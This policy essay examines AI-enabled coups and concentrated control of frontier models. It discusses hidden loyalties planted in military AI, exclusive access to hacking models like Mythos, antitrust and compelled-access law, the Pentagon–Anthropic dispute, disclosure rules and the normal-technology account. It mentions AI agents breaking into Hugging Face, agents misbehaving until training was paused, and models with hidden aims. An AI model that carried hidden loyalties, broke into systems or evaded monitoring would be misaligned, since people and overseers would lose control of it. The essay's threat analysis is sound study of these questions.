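The strongest models could help a president find legal loopholes, write propaganda and outmanoeuvre opponents. They may already be good at some of this. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) cites a controversial Swiss study in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15 percent of the time. But the paper also reports no sign that AI let small groups seriously threaten a nation's survival. Davidson expects AI to become good at political strategy later than at coding or mathematics, because a computer can check a proof at once but nobody can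 quickly tell whether a political plan was good.

Davidson thinks a president could take power with loyal weapons and no special access, but he told AXRP it was "a lot less clear" whether exclusive access alone would be enough. The obvious use for exclusive access would be to get loyal systems into the armed forces. Otherwise the president would need AI clever enough to design decisive new weapons, and factories to make them. So both routes normally depend on the armed forces adopting AI widely, even if nobody else ever uses it.

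### Obstacles to both routes

Armies have been slow to automate, as the Pentagon's Replicator drone programme showed, but Davidson and colleagues argue that rivalry or war could speed up automation. A plotter may not need a fully automated army to seize power. Davidson thinks it would be enough if, in a constitutional crisis, 10 percent of an army's machines obeyed the plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing.

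Staging a coup with an automated army would be harder for a company than for a president. The army would consist of hundreds of systems from different makers, and the company would have to get its hidden loyalty into enough of them while military engineers searched for foreign tampering. Davidson told AXRP that this "might just turn out not to be doable". He knew of no weapons manufacturer that had staged a coup, and he said this was because soldiers operate the weapons and several companies make them. Neither obstacle would remain if weapons were autonomous and a single AI developer dominated.

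Other people can also switch off a company's computers, because data centres depend on outside electricity and network connections, and a government can order a company to stop. Anthropic shut off two of its models on the day the government's June order arrived. A developer could likewise cut off a president who used its model over the internet, but not one whose government ran a copy on its own machines. This check works only if somebody learns of the plot in time, and weapons that carry their own software would keep working after the data centre shut down.

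Staff are the people most likely to discover a plot. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, regardless of what the others do. The plot would stay secret 0.6 percent of the time if it needed 100 people, 60 percent if it needed ten, and 86 percent if it needed three. Davidson agrees that a company would fail if it asked its employees to keep quiet about a coup, but he worries about the period after AI has replaced most of them. Anthropic's own figures suggest that this had not happened by August 2026.

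A plot can also be discovered years later. Someone might find a model's hidden loyalty by running better tests on an old copy the company kept, or by examining training records. Davidson thinks these risks could deter a company for most of the period when AI is improving fastest.

Rival developers could inspect each other's models, and the public could use similar models to defend itself. Davidson told the interviewer Daniel Filan that exclusive access would leave other people with weaker AI for stopping a plotter, and that even equally good AI would not help them if the government owned the weapons and chose the software. Competition is therefore a better check on a company than on a president.

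Courts can declare an order illegal, but they rely on others to enforce their rulings. Davidson and colleagues argue similarly that if a supreme court claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, the armed forces would probably ignore it. American soldiers swear loyalty to the Constitution, which Davidson considers the main reason a president could not now use them for a coup. He is not confident that current law would forbid an army of robots that simply obeyed the president, though he thinks such an army would violate the Constitution's clear intention. With a robot army, courts would keep their power only if the robots refused illegal orders.

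Finally, the plotters have to trust their AI. Filan pointed out that a company able to build a model with hidden aims should worry that the model has hidden aims of its own. Davidson replied that the company could have better tests than outsiders, but accepted that fear of misalignment might stop it from pushing its systems into the army. That fear is reasonable, since OpenAI learned only afterward that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

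Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, and called the number "very made up". The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives the same estimate for such coups over the next 30 years. Davidson reached it partly by imagining two uncertain steps, each with a 40 percent chance, which gives 16 percent. He also wondered whether to add the probabilities of the company and presidential routes. The figure shows little beyond the fact that he takes the danger seriously.

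### What Mythos and Project Glasswing changed

*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a forum post of May 2026, argues that a model able to find and exploit software flaws, such as Claude Mythos Preview, reduces the number of people needed to disrupt a country. It describes a less dramatic route to power than the 2025 report does. A small group gets early access to such a model, finds weaknesses in politically important systems, and attacks them during a disputed election or succession crisis. Institutions lose public trust and struggle to coordinate. While the defenders respond too slowly, the group uses its existing connections in politics or the security services to claim authority.

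The post claims only that Mythos makes the early steps, up to the timing of the attack, more plausible. The group still needs people inside the state who will treat it as the new authority. One reader, who claims hacking experience, replied that motivated young people with ordinary tools can already break into important systems, and that the break-in is rarely the decisive act.

The post also treats two different dangers as one. The first comes from wide access: the post predicts that plots will become easier once rivals and open-weight developers have similar models. The second comes from exclusive access, which lets one company decide who can defend themselves. The post warns that plotters might try to pressure or infiltrate that company. The same reader argued that the temptation to do so grows the longer Mythos stays private. He compared the model to a radio station in Libya in 1969,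 the year of Muammar Gaddafi's coup, because control of a unique asset can decide who wins. In his view, either someone takes over the company's asset, the company seeks power itself, or the asset stops being unique.

Project Glasswing shows that a company can keep a strategically useful model from the public for months and choose who gets it. It does not show that one person or faction can have such a model to themselves, because its members included direct competitors, the NSA also had access, and an OpenAI model nearly matched it on one hacking benchmark within months. The events of June are better evidence for the presidential route, because officials took a company's best models off the market in a day and helped decide who got one of them back, although they did not take control of the models.

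Glasswing also roughly followed the 2025 report's advice to give hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems. But the report also recommended that several independent parties monitor how those people used the tools, since a member could keep a flaw to exploit instead of reporting it. The reader of the post asked whether anyone at Anthropic would notice if a member did this.

### Sharing capabilities and buying from several suppliers

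The report's main remedy for exclusive access is to let more people use or oversee each capability. It distinguishes between capabilities because some are too dangerous to publish.

| Capability | Who should have it, according to the report | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Military research | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them | Slower weapons programmes and more people who could leak secrets |
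| Hacking | Defenders of critical systems first, then others | Close monitoring, and some risk that recipients attack instead of repairing |
| AI research | Staff from several teams, auditors and public AI safety institutes | Exposed trade secrets and more opportunities for theft |
| Strategy and persuasion | The public where possible; otherwise staff, auditors, all political parties and trusted foreign governments | More manipulation by ordinary users, though the report thinks catastrophe unlikely |

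People with access to the same model may have very different amounts of computing power to run it. If a president's office can use a thousand times as much computing power on a question as the opposition can, their access isn't equal in practice. The report therefore recommends that companies disclose who uses how much computing power and for what. Full public disclosure would help rivals guess a company's plans, so the most sensitive details would go only to officials, legislators from all major parties and auditors.

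The report recommends that nobody inside a company, including the chief executive, be able to use a model that lacks safeguards on their own. Several people would have to approve each use, and the company would log it. This would slow researchers down, and the logs could become evidence in a lawsuit. Davidson also suggested on AXRP that developers deposit a copy of each model's weights with a trusted body, which could test them for hidden loyalties years later. The deposit would be another target for thieves.

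Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy autonomous systems from several suppliers, so that no single company could disable or command all of them. The suppliers must also use AI from different developers, since one developer's models could otherwise plant the same hidden loyalty in every company's product. Davidson's example is a robot that runs on OpenAI's software and that Anthropic's software can shut down. The army would pay to develop, test and maintain two systems, one of which would probably be worse. An enemy could also attack the shutdown mechanism.

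The report advises governments not to merge AI developers into a single project unless a merger is needed to reduce other risks. A merger would stop companies from racing each other, and one site is easier to guard against spies. Davidson thinks a carefully designed national project could be safer than the situation in 2025, when few rules constrained either companies or presidents, but he still prefers several regulated developers. Laws that force a company to share are another possible remedy.

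Where sharing AI capabilities is too dangerous, the report relies on training AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. Filan objected that illegal acts sometimes change countries for the better, as in the rebellion that created the United States. Davidson conceded that even a careful version of the rule might lock in too much of the existing order.

A leader who wanted power could try to remove any of these protections. The report counters that a company cannot cancel a government's oversight on its own, and that an ambitious person may never try for power if no easy opportunity appears. This argument is stronger for companies than for presidents, because a president may control the officials responsible for oversight. Legislators and judges would have to insist on the protections before the army depends on AI systems.

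## Whether antitrust law and compelled access can force sharing

Antitrust law occasionally obliges a dominant firm to deal with its rivals, but it gives them little help against a developer that has never sold its best model to anyone. Other laws let a government demand a company's products or information for itself, but using them can leave a capability in just as few hands.

### When an American firm must deal with its rivals

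The Sherman Act of 1890 allows a firm to have a monopoly but not to win or protect one by shutting others out. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a firm that isn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly can choose its own customers. A company suing for access to a rival's model therefore has to fit its case into one of a few exceptions.

The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller firm, Highlands, owned the fourth. For years skiers could buy a joint ticket for all four. The larger company ended the arrangement and then refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets even at full retail price. Highlands' market share fell from about 20 percent to 11 percent in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict against the larger company, which had given up sales and customers'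 goodwill, apparently to hurt a smaller rival.

The Court narrowed this exception in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A 1996 law had obliged Verizon, a local telephone company, to share parts of its network with competitors, and a customer of one competitor complained that Verizon had filled the competitors' orders badly. The Court rejected the antitrust claim and placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Verizon had never chosen to sell these services, which existed only "deep within the bowels of Verizon". Justice Antonin Scalia also wrote that forced sharing in general can discourage investment by both the owner and its rivals, makes judges set prices and terms, and brings competitors into negotiations where they might collude.

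A model that only its developer's staff can use resembles Verizon's network much more than Aspen's joint ticket, because the developer has not broken off an earlier arrangement or refused a rival something it sells to the public. A developer that had sold its best model for years and then cut off one competitor would be in a weaker position, but it could still win. In *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), a federal appeals court sided with Microsoft even though the company had withdrawn technical information that Novell's programmers were using. The court found that Novell had not shown that Microsoft gave up short-term profits to harm Novell.

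Lower courts have also recognised a duty to share an "essential facility". MCI, a long-distance telephone company, could not reach its customers without the local wires that AT&T controlled. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), an appeals court upheld the finding that AT&T had illegally refused to connect it, and listed four things a claimant must prove.

1. A monopolist controls the facility. Several American developers sell models of similar strength, so a rival would struggle to show that any of them has a monopoly.
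2. A competitor cannot reasonably duplicate it. Closed rivals often match a new model within weeks and open-weight developers within months, so this claim would probably fail.
3. The monopolist refuses to let the competitor use it. This is easy to prove against a developer that sells no access at all.
4. Sharing it is feasible. A developer can already serve models over the internet, but it could reply that it lacks the chips or that outsiders would misuse the model.

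The legal case for compelled sharing would be stronger if one developer's lead grew until nobody could catch up, because a claimant could then prove the monopoly and the lack of alternatives. But in *Trinko* the Supreme Court noted that it had never recognised the essential-facilities doctrine, and it declined to adopt or reject it.

### Europe's wider duty

EU law forbids companies to abuse a dominant position. European courts have ordered sharing more readily than American ones, but their basic test is still demanding. Oscar Bronner published an Austrian newspaper with less than 4 percent of national circulation, and wanted to pay for access to a much larger publisher's home-delivery network. In *Bronner* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice said that a refusal is abusive only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the firm asking, has no objective justification, and concerns something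 that firm cannot do without. Bronner could use the post, shops and kiosks, and he had not shown that a second delivery network would be uneconomic.

The EU's General Court went further in *Microsoft* (2007). Microsoft had refused to give competing makers of server software the information they needed to make their products work smoothly with Windows, which ran on more than 90 percent of desktop computers. The court upheld an order to disclose it, although Microsoft argued that the information was valuable intellectual property. It accepted that the refusal threatened effective competition and held back technical development, so the European Commission did not have to prove that every competitor would disappear.

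The latest ruling concerns Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. From 2018 Google refused to make it work with an Italian app from Enel X, a subsidiary of the energy company Enel. The app helps drivers find and pay for electric-car charging. Italy's competition authority fined Google about €102 million. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that *Bronner*'s strict requirement does not apply when a dominant company has built a platform for other firms to use. Refusing access can be abusive even if the app is commercially viable without it. The company may refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible. Otherwise it may have to build the connection within a reasonable time, and can charge for it.

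A model built only for a developer's own staff would still fall under *Bronner*, and rivals would lose as long as they could build or buy something comparable. The *Microsoft* case would not help them much, because nobody's product has to connect to an unreleased model. A developer that opens a model to selected outside firms, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, is more exposed, because it might have to justify turning others away if a court found it dominant and treated the model as a platform. Security would be a strong justification, at least for a model that can break into computers. The European rules could therefore give a dominant developer a reason to keep a model to itself.

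Even a rival with a good case would probably win too late. Highlands sued in 1979 and won in the Supreme Court in 1985. MCI's appeal ruling came nine years after it sued, and the General Court ruled against Microsoft almost nine years after the first complaint. A court can order temporary access while a case continues, but only if the claimant first shows that its claim is strong, and few refusal-to-deal claims are.

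### The decree that opened AT&T's patents

The strongest precedent for forced sharing is the decree AT&T agreed to in January 1956 to settle a US government lawsuit. The government had sued in 1949 to separate AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone system, from its equipment maker, Western Electric. The decree let AT&T keep Western Electric but required it to stay out of most other businesses and license all its existing patents to American companies, nearly always free of charge. It covered about 7,800 patents, including those on the transistor, the switch used to build computer chips.

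In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) measured the decree's effect by comparing later patents' citations to AT&T's patents with citations to similar patents from the same years and fields that the decree did not cover. Over the first five years, other companies' innovation building on AT&T's patents rose by about 17 percent, mainly because of young and small companies. The increase came entirely from outside the telephone equipment industry, where AT&T still bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, so a competitor with a free licence had hardly anyone to sell to.

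The decree therefore spread AT&T's technology without weakening its telephone monopoly, which lasted until another antitrust case broke up the company in 1984. A similar order against an AI developer might help hospitals and software firms a great deal but do little for rival developers, who would still lack the leader's chips, staff and customers.

Compelled sharing of a frontier model would also be harder to enforce than the licensing of AT&T's patents. Anyone could already read the patents, so a free licence mostly removed a legal barrier. A withheld model is secret, and sharing it would mean either handing over the weights, which the recipient could copy or lose to thieves, or making the developer run the model for outsiders on its own computers. Someone would have to set the price, divide the computing power and decide which safeguards to keep. Patents lasted 17 years, so AT&T's were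 still useful after seven years of litigation, but a frontier model would be long out of date by then.

The government could also make a threat that a rival company cannot. No court had ruled that AT&T must license its patents, but AT&T agreed to do so because it might otherwise have lost Western Electric. A government today could get a similar concession from an AI developer only if it had a credible case for breaking up the company.

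### The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted access

A government can also demand access for itself. The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War, let the president make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and complete them before other work, and it made wilful refusal a crime. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the act's information-gathering powers to make developers report on the training of very large models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

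In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. Military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for how much AI could do in mass surveillance.

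On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military, its contractors and other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later observed that the two threats contradicted each other, since a company cannot easily be both a danger to national security and essential to it. Hegseth did not invoke the act, so the courts have not decided whether it lets a president override a company's terms of use or make the company retrain a model.

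Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. The courts reached opposite results.

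| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
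| Result | Permanent injunction against the designation and the wider ban | Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts |

Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. Once the Pentagon had a copy of Claude on its own systems, Anthropic could not see how officials used it, change it or switch it off, so the company could not sabotage an operation in progress. The day after the designation, the official whose memo justified it wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

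The D.C. Circuit judges gave more weight to what might go wrong. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that they relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. Lin had dismissed the government's complaint about a similar refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had fixed the problem. The majority found it enough that the model might fail the military, whatever its developer intended. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as requiring malice.

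The dispute was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* advises military contractors that they need to remove Anthropic's products only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

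### Whether compelled access spreads power

The AT&T decree gave thousands of companies the right to use a technology, whereas the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted to remove the remaining limits on how it could use the model. If Anthropic had given in, no one else would have gained access. The defense secretary, rather than Anthropic, would have decided whether Claude could help choose targets without human involvement or search Americans' data in bulk.

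Some people think the government should decide how the military uses AI. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Voters can also replace a president but not the head of Anthropic. This argument is strongest when the law already limits what officials may do. If the law does not yet address a new kind of surveillance, "all lawful uses" includes some that legislators never considered.

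If a head of state took the route to power that Davidson and colleagues describe, a company that could refuse access would be one of the remaining obstacles. A power to compel access would remove that obstacle for any president, good or bad. But a company's refusal provides only limited protection, since Anthropic's bans were a contract term that it could not enforce after delivery.

Competition between developers weakens this protection too. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, none of which had raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal at about the time the government cut ties with Anthropic. Buying from several suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, lets a government replace one that objects. If only one developer had a capability, its refusal would matter much more, and the government would have a stronger reason to compel that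 developer to provide it.

Refusing could also be expensive. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. That estimate may discourage other developers from refusing, though OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

Compelled access would do more to spread power if it went to several parties with different interests, such as auditors, legislators from both parties and competing firms. The AT&T decree came closest to this, though applying the same approach to a system that can write cyberattacks would be dangerous. So far, the US government's efforts to get access, including the voluntary early access in Trump's June order, have mostly served its own agencies.

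### What developers must reveal about unreleased models

Disclosure laws require much less of developers than sharing would, but regulators cannot act on a capability they don't know exists. Three sets of rules now cover models that a developer uses only internally, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares them.

| Rules | Regular reports on internal use | Reports on serious incidents |
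|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | A confidential summary every quarter of the catastrophic risks from internal use | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and in force from January 2027 | The same, plus registration of the company every two years | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
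| EU Code of Practice, for developers that sign it | A general description of the developer's safety process; a detailed report once a model counts as being on the market | At any stage of a model's life |

Under both state laws, the public learns much less than the regulator. A developer must publish a transparency report on a model only when it makes the model available to someone else. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, if their job involves managing the risk of serious incidents.

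Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these rules, one of which is scope. Both states expect a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither legislature defined the word, so a company can argue that it is still only testing. In Europe, a model that never leaves the company may count as on the market once the developer builds it into a working system, but the courts have not tested this reading.

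Another gap is timing. A company might assess a model in January, then retrain it, connect it to new tools and let it work with other models throughout February. By March, the model's abilities could have changed greatly through a series of changes that the company judged too small to report. The quarterly summary would then be out of date.

The remaining gap is regulators' lack of information. California's regulators receive summaries but not the test results they would need to check them. Kwon and Casper find this problem most severe in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025. It would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask, and they would have no reason to ask about a model used only inside a company. By contrast, nuclear regulators keep inspectors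 inside power plants, and drug companies have to submit trial plans before testing begins.

Charnock and colleagues criticise the same rules for being too vague about what reports must contain. They want developers to state which tasks their internal models perform, how long the models work without human steering, what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how much internal computing goes to models that outsiders cannot use. Such reports are limited by what the company knows about its own systems. When a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, with the company's permission, he found several previously unknown weaknesses.

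Even complete answers to these questions would cover only part of what matters for the concentration of power. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer could therefore use an unreleased model to trade shares, plan a lobbying campaign or design the next model without having to report the resulting advantage in its quarterly summary.

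## What the normal-technology account offers in reply

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about a few companies or officials controlling powerful AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists concentration of power among the serious risks of AI, alongside mass surveillance, inequality and democratic decline. They think such risks matter far more than a runaway machine if AI is a normal technology, because these risks arise when people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests. One of their examples is a company whose AI agent controls almost every consumer device. A careless company usually goes out of business eventually, but this one could cause widespread data loss first, and they consider its dominance a bigger problem than the data loss.

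They differ from people who fear a withheld capability mainly over how much a short lead matters and what governments should do about it.

### Why they want AI to spread

Nonproliferation policies include export controls, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such policies can work. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and a state or a rich company can easily afford to train a strong model. Criminals can ignore licensing rules. As training gets cheaper, inspectors would have to watch more data centres.

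"AI as Normal Technology" argues that restrictions would do damage even if governments could enforce them. With fewer developers, more products would depend on the same model and share its flaws. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s in a similar way, because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Only researchers at a few companies could study the best models closely enough to make them safer. If someone then stole a model's weights, a society that had relied on restrictions would have few other defences.

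On the normal-technology account, a company can also have a "nonproliferation mindset" if it keeps control that it could leave to its customers. One example is the "AI organization", a large and complex group of AI agents that a developer runs in parallel with ordinary organisations instead of putting agents to work inside them. The danger, on this account, is that AI systems gain more autonomy, resources and organisational ability, and so more power. OpenAI came close to this in 2026 when it ran 10,000 coordinated copies of an unreleased model on mathematics problems, although the task was narrow and the project was short.

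Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience. They recommend some measures however AI develops, including support for a free press, transparency rules for developers, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also favour open models, competition between developers, wide access to AI for defence, and several regulators instead of one. They admit that this second group of measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they want governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

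The normal-technology account cites self-driving cars as an example of several regulators working well. Federal, state and local authorities in the United States shared oversight, and Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence. Several regulators are also harder for a company to capture than one. But if they are all federal agencies that answer to the president, they offer less protection against him, which makes state laws such as California's more important.

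### The answer to Derek Thompson

Thompson accepted that AI would change the labour market slowly, but thought its dangers could justify "extraordinary" regulations that stop companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define an extraordinary intervention by three features: it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, it burdens companies not directly responsible for that harm, and it bypasses the normal policymaking process. The more of these features an intervention has, the more justification it needs.

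The normal-technology account's claim that AI will spread slowly does not help it here because, as it grants, an attacker can skip slow organisational adoption. It argues instead that restrictions would buy little time and that defenders have better ways to use that time. Adversaries, especially states, can match frontier capabilities within months. To keep a dangerous capability scarce for longer, a government would have to control open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones. It might also have to approve every release or limit where researchers can work. Each new technology could then become a reason to extend these powers.

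The normal-technology account does not oppose every restriction. It calls export controls on chips a modest intervention, and it says voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time if governments do it well.

A month later, the US government gave a good example of what they feared when it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a reported jailbreak. But it lifted the controls within three weeks, so the episode is weaker evidence that emergency powers keep growing once used.

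Narayanan and Kapoor base their confidence in defence on the history of software security. Programs that search for flaws automatically have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone could download many of them. Defenders benefited greatly because they could run these tools on their own systems, which they knew better than attackers did. Even so, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines in the early years of the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to cause another difficult period, particularly for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. They call Project Glasswing "important but insufficient".

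Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the United States has done little to prepare. Resilience requires money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) also favours resilience, and reports that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the government's cybersecurity agency for 2027. Much of the alternative to nonproliferation therefore remains a plan. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that restrictions would not repair hospitals' computers, and that the damage would be worse when the restrictions failed. The Stimson Center accepts that temporarily restricting Mythos may have been right, but warns that less friendly companies could use the precedent to control who gets AI.

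### Whether a lead of a few months matters

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss leads most directly in their May 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*. They reject the idea that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, would dominate the world. They think nobody can keep secrets in a field where hundreds of thousands of people work, mostly in private companies, and that even a few months' lead would not be critical. Like Ding, they think what matters is how well a country uses AI across its economy, and they point out that China was behind the United States in cloud computing, digitisation and workforce training.

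The events of 2026 mostly support the normal-technology account on secrecy, since rival companies usually matched new models within weeks or months. Its argument about economies is less useful for shorter contests, because an intelligence agency could copy a rival's files during a three-month lead without raising its country's productivity.

Narayanan and Kapoor's better answer is to distinguish capability from power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described "powerful AI" as able to prove unsolved theorems, order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions. They point out that the last three depend on what people allow the system to do. A coup would too, since even a brilliant model cannot command an army's drones unless someone connects it to them or it breaks in. So Narayanan and Kapoor would prioritize limiting these connections over limiting what a model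 knows.

### Military AI and a developer's own use

In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI because they say it involves classified capabilities and "unique dynamics" that need a deeper analysis. Their discussion of arms races is about accidents, so they also leave out cyberattacks on foreign countries, and their examples of misuse are mostly criminals and terrorists. They therefore say little about an intelligence agency with sole access to a strong hacking model, one of the clearest cases in which a short lead could be valuable.

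"AI as Normal Technology" compares civilian AI to nuclear power. A country that runs unsafe reactors mainly harms itself, so countries never raced to build reactors carelessly. The paper accepts that nuclear weapons were different. A secret hacking model has more in common with a weapon than with a reactor.

Leaving a subject out does not make the rest of the account wrong, and some of it may apply to armies, which also adopt technology slowly. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* gives another reason for doubt. It suggests that genius has fewer opportunities to win decisive victories than people might expect, and considers the limits of speed on the battlefield. But it also lists the weapons people fear most, such as a cyberattack that disarms an enemy completely, and its doubts about genius do little to rule out such an attack.

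A developer that uses its own model also avoids most of the delays in Narayanan and Kapoor's four-stage account. It doesn't have to design a product for strangers, persuade customers to change their habits or wait for new laws. It still has to deal with unreliable systems and train its staff, and some research requires slow experiments on people or in laboratories.

Keeping a model inside a company also avoids some of the checks that "AI as Normal Technology" relies on. The paper argues that market forces will punish poorly controlled AI and that regulators can help. Its example is self-driving cars, where Waymo's cautious approach succeeded while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit failed, partly over safety. But a model that stays inside a company has no customers to lose and usually no licence to revoke. It is more like the paper's example of social media, where harm is hard to trace to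 a product and regulators have acted slowly.

The account's best reply is that a developer cannot gain much without dealing with outsiders. To become rich or influential, it has to trade, sell, lobby or hire, which exposes it to competitors, courts and the police. It also suffers from its own mistakes, as OpenAI did when it had to pause training after its agents misbehaved. This reply works well for most businesses, but less well when the other side never learns what happened, as with a secret trading method or a theft of data.

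Among internal uses of AI, Narayanan and Kapoor's critics worry most about AI research. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander calls recursive self-improvement the main disagreement. He and his colleagues expect it to begin within 2 to 10 years and to produce models that make Narayanan and Kapoor's limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor think many of those limits lie outside the AI system and would remain. But in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they acknowledged that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens, and that an error would probably affect their whole account. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" such a break occurs.

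Proponents of the normal-technology account agree on some precautions with the team behind AI 2027, a well-known forecast of rapid progress. Their joint article, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), supports transparency from developers, independent audits and preventing unmonitored recursive self-improvement. All three would require outsiders to see inside companies.

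### Defending against a model that nobody else can use

Narayanan and Kapoor's history of automated flaw-finding depends on defenders having had the same tools as attackers. That condition fails when a model is withheld, because defenders cannot run it on their own software, learn how it behaves or check whether it has hidden aims. The Wire's *Who Gets the Good AI Model* cites Hugging Face's reliance on an open model during the July attack as an example.

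Many ordinary defences still work, because they don't depend on how an attacker found a way in.

| Defence | Does it work without access to the model? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Installing patches quickly | Yes | Does nothing about flaws that only the attacker knows |
| Separating systems and limiting what each account can do | Yes | A strong model may find a way through the barriers |
| Requiring several people to approve payments, orders or changes to software | Yes | The people may collude, or believe a convincing lie |
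| Protecting employees who report wrongdoing | Yes | Somebody honest has to know about the plan |
| Searching one's own software for flaws | Partly | A weaker model will miss some of the flaws |
| Testing the model for dangerous abilities or hidden loyalties | No | The developer decides who can test it |
| Warning of a sudden jump in capability | Mostly no | Public tests cover only models that outsiders can run |

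Separating systems delays intruders but does not make the systems safe. Several closed models got all the way through UK AISI's undefended test network, though in a real company each extra barrier gives staff another chance to notice an intruder. Checks on authority probably matter most against a small group seeking power. If an army requires two commanders and a legal officer to approve the release of a weapon, an outsider with a highly capable model still has to deceive all three or break into the system that records their approval.

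Narayanan and Kapoor have been planning their own early-warning system, based on their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents. They want it to show when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. The system could not include a model that its developer refuses to share, so a warning about the best internal models would have to come from the developer, a regulator or an employee.

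Proponents of the normal-technology account could answer that withholding causes the problem and wider release would solve it. "AI as Normal Technology" warns that if companies make models useless for finding security flaws, defenders lose out while determined adversaries train their own. That is a strong argument against long restrictions, but rejecting nonproliferation as government policy does not make a company release anything. The account lists the absence of costs to AI companies as an advantage of resilience, and it offers no rule that would force a developer to share its best model. It relies instead on competitors and open-weight developers to supply an equivalent. In 2026 they mostly did so within months, but that would stop if one developer's lead began to grow.

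### Persuasion and forecasting

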